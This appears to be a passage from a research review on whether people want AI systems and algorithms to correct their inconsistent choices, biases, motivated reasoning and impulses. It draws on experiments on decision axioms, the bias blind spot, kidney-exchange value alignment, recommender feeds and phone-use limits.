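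| Participants chose whether to follow "rules" and read that their choices were inconsistent with them | Participants chose whether to use "choice assistants" and read what the assistant would have picked | Less pressure to comply |
| Gambles appeared as separate lists of prizes and chances | The display showed what both gambles would pay for the same draw | People can see what they might regret |
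| Participants reconsidered one conflict at a time | Participants reconsidered all their choices related to an axiom together, even if there was no conflict | Repeated breaches may suggest to people that they don't want the axiom |
| Results covered people who had first accepted the axiom | Results covered everyone | People who rejected the axiom from the start now count |

The average acceptance rate was 61%, well below the 85% in Ohio. Dominance was still popular, at 83%, and 68% accepted transitivity. Only 54% accepted consistency, which here means treating two gambles alike if they offer the same chances of the same prizes. Branch independence had the lowest rate, at 40%. Under this axiom, if two gambles share a prize with the same probability, replacing that prize with another in both gambles should not change which one someone prefers.

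The researchers counted a breach as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and changing their gambles to fit it, and as intentional if they ended up declining the axiom and still breaking it. Testing each person on each of the four axioms gave 948 cases. In 59% of cases the person had not broken the axiom in the first place, and another 16% were unclear. Of the remaining quarter, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Dominance was the only axiom with roughly equal numbers of each.

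The researchers also tried to classify each participant, but the behaviour of more than half was too unclear to classify. Of the rest, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% broke axioms only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one intentionally. That last group is only about 23% of all participants.

"Intentional" may also be too strong a word. A case counted as a mistake only if the person changed their gambles, so someone who declined an axiom, broke it without noticing and then changed nothing in the final stage would be counted as intentional, even if they were only tired or confused. The researchers considered tiredness and pointed out that people had changed their minds about the axiom in 29% of the intentional cases, compared with 3% of the mistakes. Those people were clearly paying attention, but in the other 71% of cases people had declined the axiom at the start and never changed their minds,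 which could reflect either conviction or inertia.

### Which changes made the difference?

Part of the difference comes from whom the researchers counted. When Herweg and colleagues excluded everyone who had initially declined an axiom, as the Ohio analysis did, the share of breaches that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. For dominance it fell from 45% to 13%, so most of the remaining breaches were mistakes. For transitivity it fell from 73% to 43%, so neither intention nor error clearly accounted for more of the remaining breaches.

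Counting only the people who already accept a rule makes sense for finding out whether they want help following it, but researchers who want to know whether it would be safe to impose the rule on everyone must also count the people who never wanted it.

The way the gambles appeared on screen seems to matter less. Another 112 people in Bonn saw the same gambles in the Ohio format, which doesn't show what both gambles would pay on the same draw. For transitivity, consistency and branch independence, between 71% and 87% of the clear breaches were still intentional. This makes regret a less likely explanation for those breaches, because people in this group couldn't see what they might miss.

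Nobody in this group violated dominance. Regret may be why people in the other groups did, but the Ohio format also makes the better gamble obvious. In that format, both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30, but L1 has a 42% chance of paying €9 and L2 has only a 38% chance. Otherwise they pay nothing.

The counting and the display together don't explain everything. In an earlier version of the paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) analysed this extra group in the same way as the Ohio data. People changed their gambles in 11% of conflicts, dropped the axiom in 36% and left 52% as they were. For the same four axioms in Ohio, the figures were 44%, 14% and 38%. The difference was largest for transitivity, where people changed their gambles to fit the axiom in 66% of the Ohio conflicts and in none of the 42 Bonn conflicts.

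The remaining explanations include the missing reversed rules, the softer wording, the combined revisions, and differences between the gambles and between German and American students. The researchers changed all of these at once, so their effects can't be separated. The difference in gambles is a particularly plausible explanation. Herweg and colleagues compare the dominance problems in Ohio to optical illusions, and people are likely to correct an illusion once they see it. The Bonn problems came from research on regret, so they were more likely to involve choices that people would defend.

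### Revising without seeing a rule

Benjamin and colleagues gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement, without showing them any axioms. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students returned and made the decisions again. The students faced the same decision in several forms. One form might show a 50% chance of reaching a second stage with a 50% chance of a prize, while another showed a single 25% chance of the prize.

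If a student chose differently in the two forms, the researchers showed both choices together and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. The student could change either choice, change both or keep both. The researchers handled circular choices similarly, letting students rank the options or refuse to.

Among the students who came back, inconsistencies between forms fell from 22% of those possible at the start to 8% at the end of the second session. Circular choices fell from 38% to 5%. The researchers also asked students to reconsider pairs of choices that already matched, to see whether the question alone would make them change their answers. Students changed 2% of these pairs, compared with 46% of the inconsistent ones, so they weren't revising at random.

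Students may still have felt some pressure to be consistent. They read on the screen that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another, and the researchers later admitted that "and" would have been more neutral. Matching options also had the same letters in both forms, which students may have taken as a hint that their answers should match. No money was at stake, so students lost nothing by going along with the hint.

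One kind of inconsistency didn't decline. Some students chose differently depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment, even though the remaining options were identical. This happened in 14% of possible cases at both the start and the end. Like regret, it involves comparing what one has with what one could have had. Benjamin and colleagues tested a simple model in which giving up a safe investment makes people more willing to take risks, but about as many students became more cautious as bolder.

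The experiments suggest that people are glad to correct mistakes they recognize once shown, such as miscalculating a two-stage chance or missing a disguised dominant gamble. The experiments give much less support for correcting choices that depend on what might have happened instead. Transitivity is harder to judge because students in both American experiments usually repaired their circular choices, while people in Bonn usually kept them.

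### Are revised choices what people really want?

Economists use the term "preference purification" for trying to recover someone's true preferences by removing the effects of error. Benjamin and colleagues defend a cautious version. They assume that people's reconsidered choices are closer than their first choices to what they would want if they deliberated fully and made no reasoning errors. They cite Railton's account of a person's good in support.

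Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden deny that people have a consistent inner chooser whose preferences economists could recover. In the regret example, someone picks L2 when the display shows what both gambles would pay for each draw, and L1 when it lists only the prizes and their chances. They understand both displays and make no arithmetic errors. If there is no inner chooser, neither choice may be the true one, and this person may simply care about regret when they can see it coming. The objection resembles Enoch's point about the watch.

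The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in 2016 that purification doesn't require an inner chooser. Benjamin and colleagues quote his description of purified preferences as "an account, which the agent can affirm or dispute, of what matters most" to that person. On this view, economists are summarizing what a real person cares about, and that person can tell them they are wrong. Hausman also warned that purified preferences are of doubtful use if nobody can learn about them from what people do.

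Benjamin and colleagues offer their procedure as one way to learn about people's preferences. They compared students' choices across two sessions, because students could have made their answers consistent within each session without settling on the same choices in both. The choices matched 68% of the time before revision and 72% after. This is some evidence that revision brings people closer to a stable view, but the improvement is small, and repeated answers also drift for other reasons.

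The students' explanations support both sides. When they revised an inconsistent pair, 46% chose the explanation "I made a mistake when I first chose", which is what we would expect if the procedure purified their preferences. But 38% chose "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues think these students came to understand their preferences better. If the students meant it literally, though, the procedure changed their preferences instead of uncovering them.

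Nielsen and Rehbeck avoid much of the dispute by defining a mistake as a choice that violates an axiom and that the person would not keep once they understood the axiom and their choices. In 2010, Gilboa had similarly proposed letting people judge for themselves whether their behaviour was rational. Nielsen and Rehbeck's definition does not assume an inner chooser, but applying it requires a fair way of asking people whether they would keep their choices. The Bonn results suggest that the same person might disown a choice under one procedure and defend it under another.

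Other ways of detecting mistakes don't settle the matter either. *When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on a well-known pattern of choices that breaks independence, in experiments with more than 4,000 people. Checking whether people had misunderstood the gambles gave no sign that the pattern was an error. Comparing the gambles with similar tasks that had a right answer because they involved no risk suggested that it was an error. Asking people how confident they were suggested that not showing the pattern was the error. The researchers concluded that the last two methods were unreliable and that the first missed many bad choices.

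Bernheim and colleagues also distinguish between misunderstanding a choice and having the wrong aim. Researchers can show that someone misread the odds. It is much less clear what evidence could show that someone who understood the options and picked the best one by their own criteria should have used different criteria. An AI that told someone about L1's better odds would be correcting a possible misunderstanding, but if it switched them to L1 without asking, it would be deciding that their regret shouldn't count.

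## Do people want their prejudices and slanted reasoning removed?

A researcher can show someone two conflicting choices between gambles and ask about them, but a prejudice is harder to point to. A commuter who skips one columnist with a foreign surname may just dislike the column, and only a long run of skipping such columnists suggests prejudice. People often correct a prejudice once they notice it, but they are bad at noticing it in themselves. They also defend some slants they know they have, usually because they think those slants are morally right.

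### The bias blind spot

Most people think they are less prone to bias than others are. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot, and *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) credits the idea to a 2002 paper by Pronin and colleagues. *Developing the Bias Blind Spot* reports it in children as young as seven, about the age when they first recognize that bias is possible. Training doesn't seem to remove it. In *Biases in ecological research*, scientists rated their own studies as much less at risk of bias than other people's, and the gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers.

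The usual explanation is that people judge bias in themselves and in others from different evidence. Someone who invites only men to speak on a panel remembers choosing them but not thinking about gender. An audience member sees that all the speakers are men. Because bias is often unconscious, the organizer can search their memory honestly and find no sign of it.

Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, asked 1,014 people about 16 everyday situations. Half predicted their own reactions and half predicted someone else's. In one situation, a professor evaluates a job candidate whom the professor knows and likes, and who has published about as much as the rest of the department. Participants answered on a scale from −4 to +4, where positive numbers meant that earlier opinions would sway the person. On average, they predicted a little bias in other people (0.26) and practically none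 in themselves (0.02), a gap of 0.43 standard deviations.

A second study found the same kind of gap for sexism, ageism, racism and classism. In both studies, the gap was wider among people who believed more strongly that such biases exist, so teaching people that bias is common may mostly help them spot it in other people. The gap closed when participants judged themselves and another person side by side in the same situation.

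Asking people which of their prejudices an AI should correct has a serious problem: the answers will leave out the prejudices that people don't know they have.

### One's own choices, with an algorithm's name on them

Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024), in *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, found a way to make people judge their own choices as an outsider would. They ran nine experiments with more than 6,000 people in all. In the first, described in Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*, participants rated how likely they were to rent fictional Airbnb listings. Each listing gave a star rating and a host's name, which was either distinctively African American or distinctively white.

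Participants then read about research on how a host's race can influence such ratings. Finally, they judged, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely it was that bias had affected a set of ratings. One group saw their own ratings under their own name. Two other groups also saw their own ratings, but labeled as coming from an algorithm or from another participant. A fourth group saw ratings from a real algorithm that had learned from their choices.

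People saw more bias in ratings they thought came from an algorithm than in their own, even when the ratings were identical. They saw about as much bias in an algorithm's ratings as in another person's. The pattern was the same for age, gender and attractiveness, and for profiles of drivers as well as hosts. Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, by Morewedge, reports that the pattern held among participants who belonged to the group that the bias harms. It also held when people could earn a bonus for giving the same verdict as another participant who had seen the same ratings, which gave them a reason not to flatter themselves.

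Identical ratings can't differ in how biased they are, so people were either too easy on themselves or too hard on the algorithm. General suspicion of algorithms probably isn't the main cause, since participants were just as hard on other people. The participants most prone to the blind spot also differed most in how they judged themselves and the algorithm.

The pattern did not appear for star ratings. People were as willing to say that stars had influenced their own choices as to say that stars had influenced the algorithm. They had no reason to deny it, since preferring a five-star flat is nothing to be ashamed of. Participants apparently saw star ratings as a respectable influence, and race as an unacceptable one, before anyone asked them to correct anything.

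In the last experiment, participants could change the ratings they had just judged. They were more likely to correct ratings they attributed to an algorithm, and the corrections made those ratings less biased.

### Editing a model of oneself

A news app could use this finding by showing the commuter a model trained on their taps, pointing out that it ranks columnists with foreign surnames lower, and offering to change this. The commuter would probably accept more often than if the app accused them of avoiding foreigners. The app wouldn't need to deceive anyone, because the experiments worked with real algorithms as well as disguised ratings.

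It is less clear what the commuter would be endorsing. Morewedge notes that people blame the algorithm even when it has learned from their own choices. Someone who edits the model may think they are repairing faulty software, without forming any wish about their own reactions. Their edits could still produce a fairer feed, but they are weak evidence of a second-order preference.

The app would also have to know which prejudice to ask about. Celiktutan and colleagues told participants about the relevant bias before asking them to look for it. People do much worse without such a hint. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an online experiment on hiring, 130 participants received biased recommendations from an algorithm. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed a bias, 76 said they had not. Whoever writes the list of biases to check therefore greatly influences which ones people correct.

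An AI that explains its rankings might even restore the blind spot. Participants in the 2024 experiments saw ratings without reasons, so they had to judge by results. Today's assistants can give a fluent reason for any ranking. If the app explains that it ranked a columnist low because her sentences are long, the commuter may accept this as readily as if they had made the excuse themselves.

The model may also exaggerate the prejudice. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automating Automaticity* that snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones, and their laboratory experiment suggests that algorithms become more biased when they learn from more automatic behaviour. If the commuter taps in a hurry, correcting the model might only bring it closer to what they would choose when paying attention, so this is probably the easiest kind of prejudice to justify removing.

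People who have used a biased model for a while may be poor judges of it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that a biased algorithm increased people's bias as much as an accurate one increased their accuracy, yet participants reported that the biased one had influenced them less. After a year of a slanted feed, the commuter might see nothing odd in the model. It would be safer to ask people early, or to show them a model built from their older choices for comparison.

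### Leaving race out of kidney exchange

Another approach is to ask people, before they make any choices, which attributes should count. They can then say that race should not count without admitting that it has ever influenced them.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried this with a medical decision in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors with each other. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, but sometimes several sets tie. The researchers wanted the tie-breaking to reflect ordinary people's moral judgements.

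The researchers first asked 100 online workers to name four attributes of patients that a policy for allocating kidneys "morally ought to take into account" and four it ought not to. Age was the most popular attribute to include, with 80 people for it and 10 against, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Health problems linked to behaviour and other health problems came next. Most participants did not consider race an acceptable attribute. The researchers kept only the top three attributes.

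Another 289 people then chose between two imaginary patients at a time. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. The 30-year-old who drank rarely and had no other major health problem won 94% of comparisons, and the 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission won 6%.

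A statistical model turned these choices into a score for each type of patient. The predicted chance that people prefer patient *i* to patient *j* is

*P*(*i* over *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

where *p* is the patient's score. The most popular patient scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24, so the model predicts that people would pick the first about 81% of the time. Scores like these pick up anything in the descriptions that influences people. If the descriptions had mentioned race and people had reacted to it, the algorithm might have learned to do the same. In simulations, the algorithm with these scores found kidneys for the most popular type of patient nearly twice as often as for the least popular, whereas the standard algorithm treated all types about equally.

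Freedman and colleagues write that people often show racial and gender biases "that they themselves reject as improper" and would want a machine to avoid. They admit that leaving race out only reduces this problem, because subtler forms of bias can remain. They never showed participants a patient's race, so we don't know how much bias the omission removed.

Their rule also followed the majority, so the algorithm counted age even though ten people said it should not. This may be unavoidable in a public policy, but an AI that serves one person could let that person choose which factors count. The choice would have to vary with the decision, so a general instruction to ignore age would be too crude. Celiktutan and colleagues treated age as an irrelevant influence when people rated drivers, while most of the people Freedman and colleagues asked thought it was a proper reason for giving someone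 a kidney.

### Blinding

People sometimes hide information from themselves to avoid bias. Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2024), in *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, describe orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen, which has increased the proportion of women they hire. The paper also describes people who chose not to read the files that the East German secret police had kept on them. Some, including the novelist Günter Grass, didn't want to be biased against a friend or colleague who had informed on them, perhaps under coercion.

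Grass's choice is unusually good evidence of a second-order preference. He expected to react in a way he thought might be unfair, and to prevent that, he gave up information he could easily have had. Like a commitment device, this only works for a bias that someone can foresee, but it doesn't require them to admit that they are already biased.

An algorithm can still be racially biased when it isn't given people's race. Hertwig and colleagues discuss a widely used American algorithm that picked out high-risk patients for extra care without information about their race. It used past health costs to estimate how ill people were. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients because these patients had less access to care, so the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than white patients who were just as ill. Using postcodes can cause similar bias in places with a history of segregation.

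It matters whether the people who produced the data could see the information being removed. The participants who compared kidney patients never saw race, so they couldn't react to it directly. But the commuter could see the columnists' surnames when choosing what to tap. Deleting the surnames from the data now would leave traces of the prejudice, perhaps as an apparent dislike of articles on migration. To get cleaner data, the app would have to hide the bylines for a few weeks and learn from what the commuter read then.

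Withholding information to prevent bias sometimes harms the people it is supposed to protect. Women in the US are less likely to reoffend than men with similar criminal histories, so a risk score that ignores gender overestimates women's risk. Hertwig and colleagues report that using gender would reduce detentions, especially of women, with no loss of public safety. Someone who tells an AI to ignore gender may really want it to treat women fairly, but in this case the two instructions lead to different decisions. People would need to see the consequences of both before their approval of either meant much.

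### Slants that people defend

So far, people have mostly disowned the biases they could see. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) found a large exception in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*. They call reasoning biased if it is influenced by anything unrelated to whether a belief is accurate, such as whether holding the belief is respectful.

In the first study, 347 Americans considered claims such as "God exists" and "people have free will". They said whether they believed each claim, which way their evidence pointed, and whether believing it would make them a better friend or more useful to society. When people thought their evidence did not favour a claim, they believed it 17% of the time. This rose to 43% for the fifth of beliefs with the highest moral value, and the people who held these beliefs anyway generally felt justified.

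In the next experiment, 1,070 people read about one of two real studies of restaurant tipping in Houston, published in the 1990s. The studies used very similar methods, but one found that ethnic minorities tipped less than white customers and the other found no difference. Some participants learned only what the researchers wanted to find out, while others also learned the results. All participants then rated the study's quality from 1 to 7.

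| Study | Average rating without the results | Average rating with the results |
|---|---|---|
| Minorities tipped less | 3.84 | 3.49 |
| No difference | 3.63 | 3.65 |

People rated the first study lower once they knew its result. Prior knowledge doesn't explain this, because people in a pilot survey had guessed, without much confidence, that Black customers tipped less. If anything, the first result should have been easier to believe.

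Participants were also aware of this influence on their judgment. Those who had read the unwelcome result were more likely to say that concerns about disrespect had influenced their rating (4.24 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.59 among people who had read about the same study without its results). When Cusimano and Lombrozo asked whether this influence had been too strong, too weak or about right, 74% of all participants said it was about right. In a further experiment with 700 people, participants did not show the blind spot for this kind of bias, attributing no more of it to others than to themselves.

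The 74% figure calls for caution, partly because it includes people in the other groups, whose ratings showed no sign of bias. Everyone had also just told the researchers how disrespectful they found it to judge tipping by race, so saying that this had influenced them too much would have meant partly taking back that answer. The effect on the ratings was also only about a third of a point. Still, people who regarded their slant as an error had an easy way to say so, and few did.

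This complicates any plan to remove both prejudice and slanted reasoning, because the slant here came from a wish not to be prejudiced. An AI that made these participants assess the two studies evenly would push them towards a belief about Black customers that many of them considered disrespectful. They can't have both corrections in full, and most seem to prefer keeping the slant.

### Loyalty or error?

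Loyalty raises the same issue when the evidence suggests that a friend has committed a crime. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people treat moral obligations as legitimate grounds for believing something that an impartial look at the evidence wouldn't support. People demand less evidence for a morally good belief than for a morally risky one, and sometimes tell others to hold beliefs that the evidence doesn't favour.

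People seem to see slanted reasoning as loyalty when it is for someone else's sake. In the survey about God and free will, the moral value of a belief helped predict whether people held it, even after the researchers took evidence into account. Once the analysis included moral value, whether the belief made life easier or made people better liked did not improve the prediction. The contrast between moral and personal benefits was weaker in people's own explanations. When asked to divide up their reasons for a belief, they gave 59% of the weight to evidence, 16% to moral benefits and 12% to personal ones.

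It probably also matters whom the loyalty harms. Nobody is worse off if the professor likes Bill and thinks well of his work over dinner, but another candidate may lose a job if the professor does the same on a hiring committee. I suspect many people would defend the loyalty at dinner and disown it on the committee, but none of these experiments varied who was harmed.

A manager who favours applicants from their own town can call that loyalty as well. If they still approve of the favouritism after seeing the pattern in their decisions, it isn't an error by their own standards, and idealizing their preferences would leave it in place. The objection to it then has to be moral, like Railton's objection to cruelty, and based on what the manager owes the other applicants.

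An AI that serves such people would need to know whether they have overlooked a slant or approve of it. The correction experiment can't distinguish the two, because someone who leaves a biased rating alone may not see the bias or may not mind it. Cusimano and Lombrozo come closer by asking people how much something influenced them and then whether that was too much. Researchers could ask people the same two questions about a model of their own choices, where the blind spot is weaker. A commuter who agreed that surnames had influenced the model, and said the influence was about right, would be knowingly defending a prejudice.

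## Do people want their impulses overruled?

People admit to impulses much more readily than to prejudices. Many say they scroll or snack more than they would like, and some arrange to be stopped, mostly by limits that they set themselves and can loosen later. By contrast, in one British survey, most people with bipolar disorder wanted doctors to be able to override their refusal of treatment during a future episode.

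### Wishing for a different attitude

Kenneth DeMarree, Christian Wheeler and colleagues have studied the gap between the attitudes people have and the ones they wish they had. Khambatta, Wheeler and colleagues write that people commonly want to feel differently than they do about a politician, company, social group or even their own partner.

DeMarree's team reported in 2014 that these gaps predict how ambivalent people feel, and in 2017 that wanting a different attitude affects how people process information and behave. A desired attitude can therefore be more than a polite survey answer, but it could also bias people's reasoning. Someone who wishes they liked their sister's husband may dwell on his good points. An AI that helped them do this would serve their ideal preference by making their judgement less even-handed.

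Many people already behave as they would ideally like to. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, asked about 2,000 American adults how much they would ideally have used their phones over the past three weeks. About 42% were happy with their use and only 0.5% thought it too low. The rest thought they used their phones too much and, on average, would ideally have used them 34% less. The average participant wanted to use Facebook 22% less but didn't want to change their use of email, news or maps.

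### Recommending what people ideally want

Khambatta and colleagues tested what happens when an algorithm serves people's ideal preferences. The 898 people who rated articles in their first study also reported how likely they were to read each one now and to save it for later. The researchers used these answers to train two models. From someone's reactions to 42 articles, one model predicted which of ten further articles the person actually most wanted to read, and the other predicted which one they would ideally read.

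In the main experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to the same 42 posts and then received one recommendation from the "actual" model, the "ideal" model or a random draw. Both models did better than the random draw on every measure. To compare the two models, the researchers looked at the 2,504 people for whom they would have picked different articles. The actual model was more likely to pick a celebrity paternity scandal, and the ideal model was more likely to pick personal finance tips.

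| Measure (1 to 7 unless stated) | Actual model | Ideal model |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

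Of the people given an ideal recommendation, 60% turned it down, expecting to get a random article instead. Everyone had to read the recommended article anyway, which makes this a small experiment in overruling people. The researchers found no sign that the ideal model's benefits depended on whether someone had chosen to read its pick. Among people who had turned down their recommendation, those who got the ideal one were also more interested in reading similar articles in future. Perhaps people expect worthy articles to be duller than they are. But reading a short article in a paid survey is a mild imposition, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether they minded.

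The ideal model did well partly because following it meant giving up little of what people currently wanted. Khambatta and colleagues checked this using ratings from their first study, for people on whom the two models disagreed. On the 100-point scale of ideal preferences, the ideal model's picks averaged 65 and the actual model's averaged 50. On the scale of actual preferences, the actual model's picks averaged 57 and the ideal model's averaged 52. People who followed the ideal model would therefore give up about four points of actual preference for about fifteen points of ideal preference. The researchers had also chosen the ten articles for their large gaps between the two ratings. Following the ideal model might mean giving up much more on a real platform, which can search millions of posts for one that a user can't resist.

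Each person also judged only one article, right after reading it, so the experiment can't show whether people would stick with a worthier feed for a month. The two groups' ratings of how likely they were to use the service again differed by only 0.18 points.

Almost all of the ideal model's advantages were self-reported. Someone who thinks it respectable to want an article on personal finance probably also thinks it respectable to feel better off for having read it. If so, the pressure to seem respectable would affect both the ratings that trained the model and the answers that showed it worked. The amounts people said they would pay were hypothetical, and almost half the participants in a pilot study said they would pay nothing. The measure closest to real behaviour was whether people chose to read the article, and it favoured the actual model.

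Even the average of 3.91 for feeling better off is slightly below the middle of the scale. People felt better off with the ideal recommendations than with the alternative, but this is a modest achievement because the alternative was often about a paternity scandal.

### Why algorithms learn impulses

Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* that algorithms that learn from behaviour learn people's "wants" rather than their "shoulds". The behaviour usually reflects what is immediately rewarding, not what people would have chosen in advance or are glad of afterwards. Netflix users, for example, tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow ones that the algorithm recommends.

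The circumstances of a choice can mislead an algorithm as well. Workers may save more for retirement when the money comes out of future pay rises than when it comes out of present income. An algorithm trained on their choices would infer that people like saving or that they don't, depending on which arrangement the workers had.

*Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) describes two reasons why someone might say one thing and do another. They may not understand what they really want, in which case their behaviour is the better guide. Or they may be unhappy with their behaviour, and recommendations based on it will make that behaviour harder to change. A commuter who asks for the budget report but taps the gossip could be in either position.

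Morewedge and colleagues also suggest that someone may value learning about the economy but read the sports news because it is all they can manage after work. Such a reader understands themselves well and may see nothing to correct. An app that gave them the budget report every evening would follow their general values but ignore how tired they were.

Replacing clicks with survey answers is too simple a remedy. Morewedge and colleagues point out that people often can't explain their own preferences. A diner may know that they prefer the nachos but not why. The researchers favour combining what people say with what they do, and observing behaviour over a longer period. A company could then see that someone who watches videos until 2 a.m. tends to delete the app a week later.

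### A feed built from what people say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tried ranking a real social media feed by users' stated preferences. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the feed that Twitter's algorithm had chosen to maximize engagement, such as likes and replies, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed.

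Users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each of these. The researchers scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and built a third feed from the ten tweets with the highest scores.

| Average across users | Newest first | Ranked by engagement | Ranked by stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to see such tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Anger of the tweet's author (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
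| Happiness of the reader (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| Tweets hostile to the author's political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% |

The 0.89 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the same answers to build the feed and to score it. The comparison between the other two feeds is more informative. Twitter's algorithm had a great deal of data about each user, yet users wanted its picks barely more than the newest tweets. They wanted its political picks less than the newest political tweets, with average scores of 0.47 and 0.52. Internal tests at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed, so the algorithm increased usage without showing people much more of what they said they wanted.

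Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences reduced anger and hostility compared with the engagement feed, but users rejected tweets that attacked their own side and kept those that attacked the other. Tweets hostile to the user's opponents made up about 34% of political tweets in the engagement feed and 33% in the stated-preference feed. Many people seem to endorse hostility to their political opponents when asked, or at least not to mind it, so it may be more than an impulse.

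The researchers also tried subtracting half a point from the score of any tweet that expressed such hostility. Since the original scores were whole numbers, a hostile tweet that someone wanted still ranked above any tweet they were indifferent to. The penalty mostly broke ties, yet it cut the share of political tweets hostile to the user's opponents to 17% and satisfied users' stated preferences just as well. Users had not asked for this change; it reflected the researchers' own judgement about what was good for users or for society.

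Users gave these ratings one tweet at a time in a half-hour survey, so they did not reflect long on each one. Even so, Milli and colleagues (2025) report in the published version of their study that 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that many platforms already use such survey answers in their rankings, and that doing so can keep users coming back. Rankings still rely mostly on engagement, partly because companies have far more clicks than survey answers.

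More recent evidence suggests that some kinds of engagement reflect people's values much better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition. They compared each person's ranking of these values with the values expressed in posts. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly, and −1 that they were opposite. The correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow, but −0.15 for the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts.

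The posts that people liked or reposted generally fitted their values. Replies fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, probably because people often reply to argue. Code that Twitter released in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so someone who can't resist arguing may get more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues had data on only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people, and they say this explanation still needs a causal test. If it is right, a platform could stop catering to some impulses by giving less weight to replies, without asking people anything.

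### Limits on phone use

Using a commitment device means giving something up, unlike telling a researcher that you want a better feed. In the phone experiment mentioned earlier, 78% of the people offered screen-time limits kept binding ones to the end. Allcott and colleagues studied Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants could set a daily limit for each app, and any change took effect the next day, so they couldn't raise a limit at the moment they were tempted.

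When an app reached its limit, most participants could "snooze" the limit to give themselves more time. The extra time began immediately or after two, five or twenty minutes, depending on which version they had been randomly assigned. One group couldn't snooze at all. Anyone could turn off the whole system permanently, and about 4% did.

Participants used the snooze a lot. If the limits had applied strictly to participants' earlier habits, phone use would have fallen by an average of 53 minutes a day. Use of the six kinds of app actually fell by 22 minutes, and Allcott and colleagues attribute most of the difference to snoozing. About half of the time saved went to other apps on the phone. People wanted a limit but also wanted to break it fairly often. Some of the snoozing was probably weakness, but a person who needed to look up an address after reaching their browser limit had a good reason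 to snooze it.

After three weeks with the limits, the average participant would have given up $4.20 to keep them for another three. About 58% would have given up something, and 20% more than $10. In another part of the experiment, the researchers offered people a choice between a fixed payment and a bonus for using the apps less. Twenty-four percent said they valued the bonus more because they wanted an incentive to cut down, even if it might mean a smaller payment.

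The limits also improved self-reported addiction and well-being two to three times as much among people who had shown more interest in restricting their phone use beforehand. Participants were fairly realistic about their self-control, since those without limits or a bonus underestimated their future use by only about 4%.

Demand for limits depends a lot on how people come across them. Before offering the limits, the researchers asked participants how much they would ideally use each app, then encouraged them to set limits to match. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief by the researchers, notes that most phones and large platforms already offer limits but people rarely use them. People may want limits but never get round to finding them in a settings menu, or many may agree to a limit if a researcher suggests one. In another trial, *The Behavioral Economics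 of Social Media*, participants also set limits without payment and used their phones less, but they too were encouraged to set limits.

### Signing up for the opposite

A good way to test whether people mean it when they accept a restriction is to offer them the opposite one. Nielsen and Rehbeck did this with reversed axioms, which few people accepted. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) did something similar with gym visits, with much less reassuring results.

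Carrera and colleagues offered gym members commitment contracts that penalized them for missing a target and paid them nothing for meeting it. Many people accepted contracts to go to the gym more, and those contracts increased exercise. But about half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less, and it's hard to see why anyone would want both. The researchers also found that accepting a contract had little to do with whether people had self-control problems or thought they did.

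In Allcott and colleagues' summary, people may accept commitment devices because of noise in their decisions or because they want to please the experimenter. Some may also have misunderstood the contract, or used it to declare that they intended to exercise. Demand for the contracts fell when Carrera and colleagues gave people information about how plans and later behaviour diverge. If people had been signing up because they understood their own weakness, a reminder of it should have made the contracts more attractive. The researchers estimate that offering the contracts left people worse off overall, and that paying people for each visit would have produced the same increase in exercise more efficiently.

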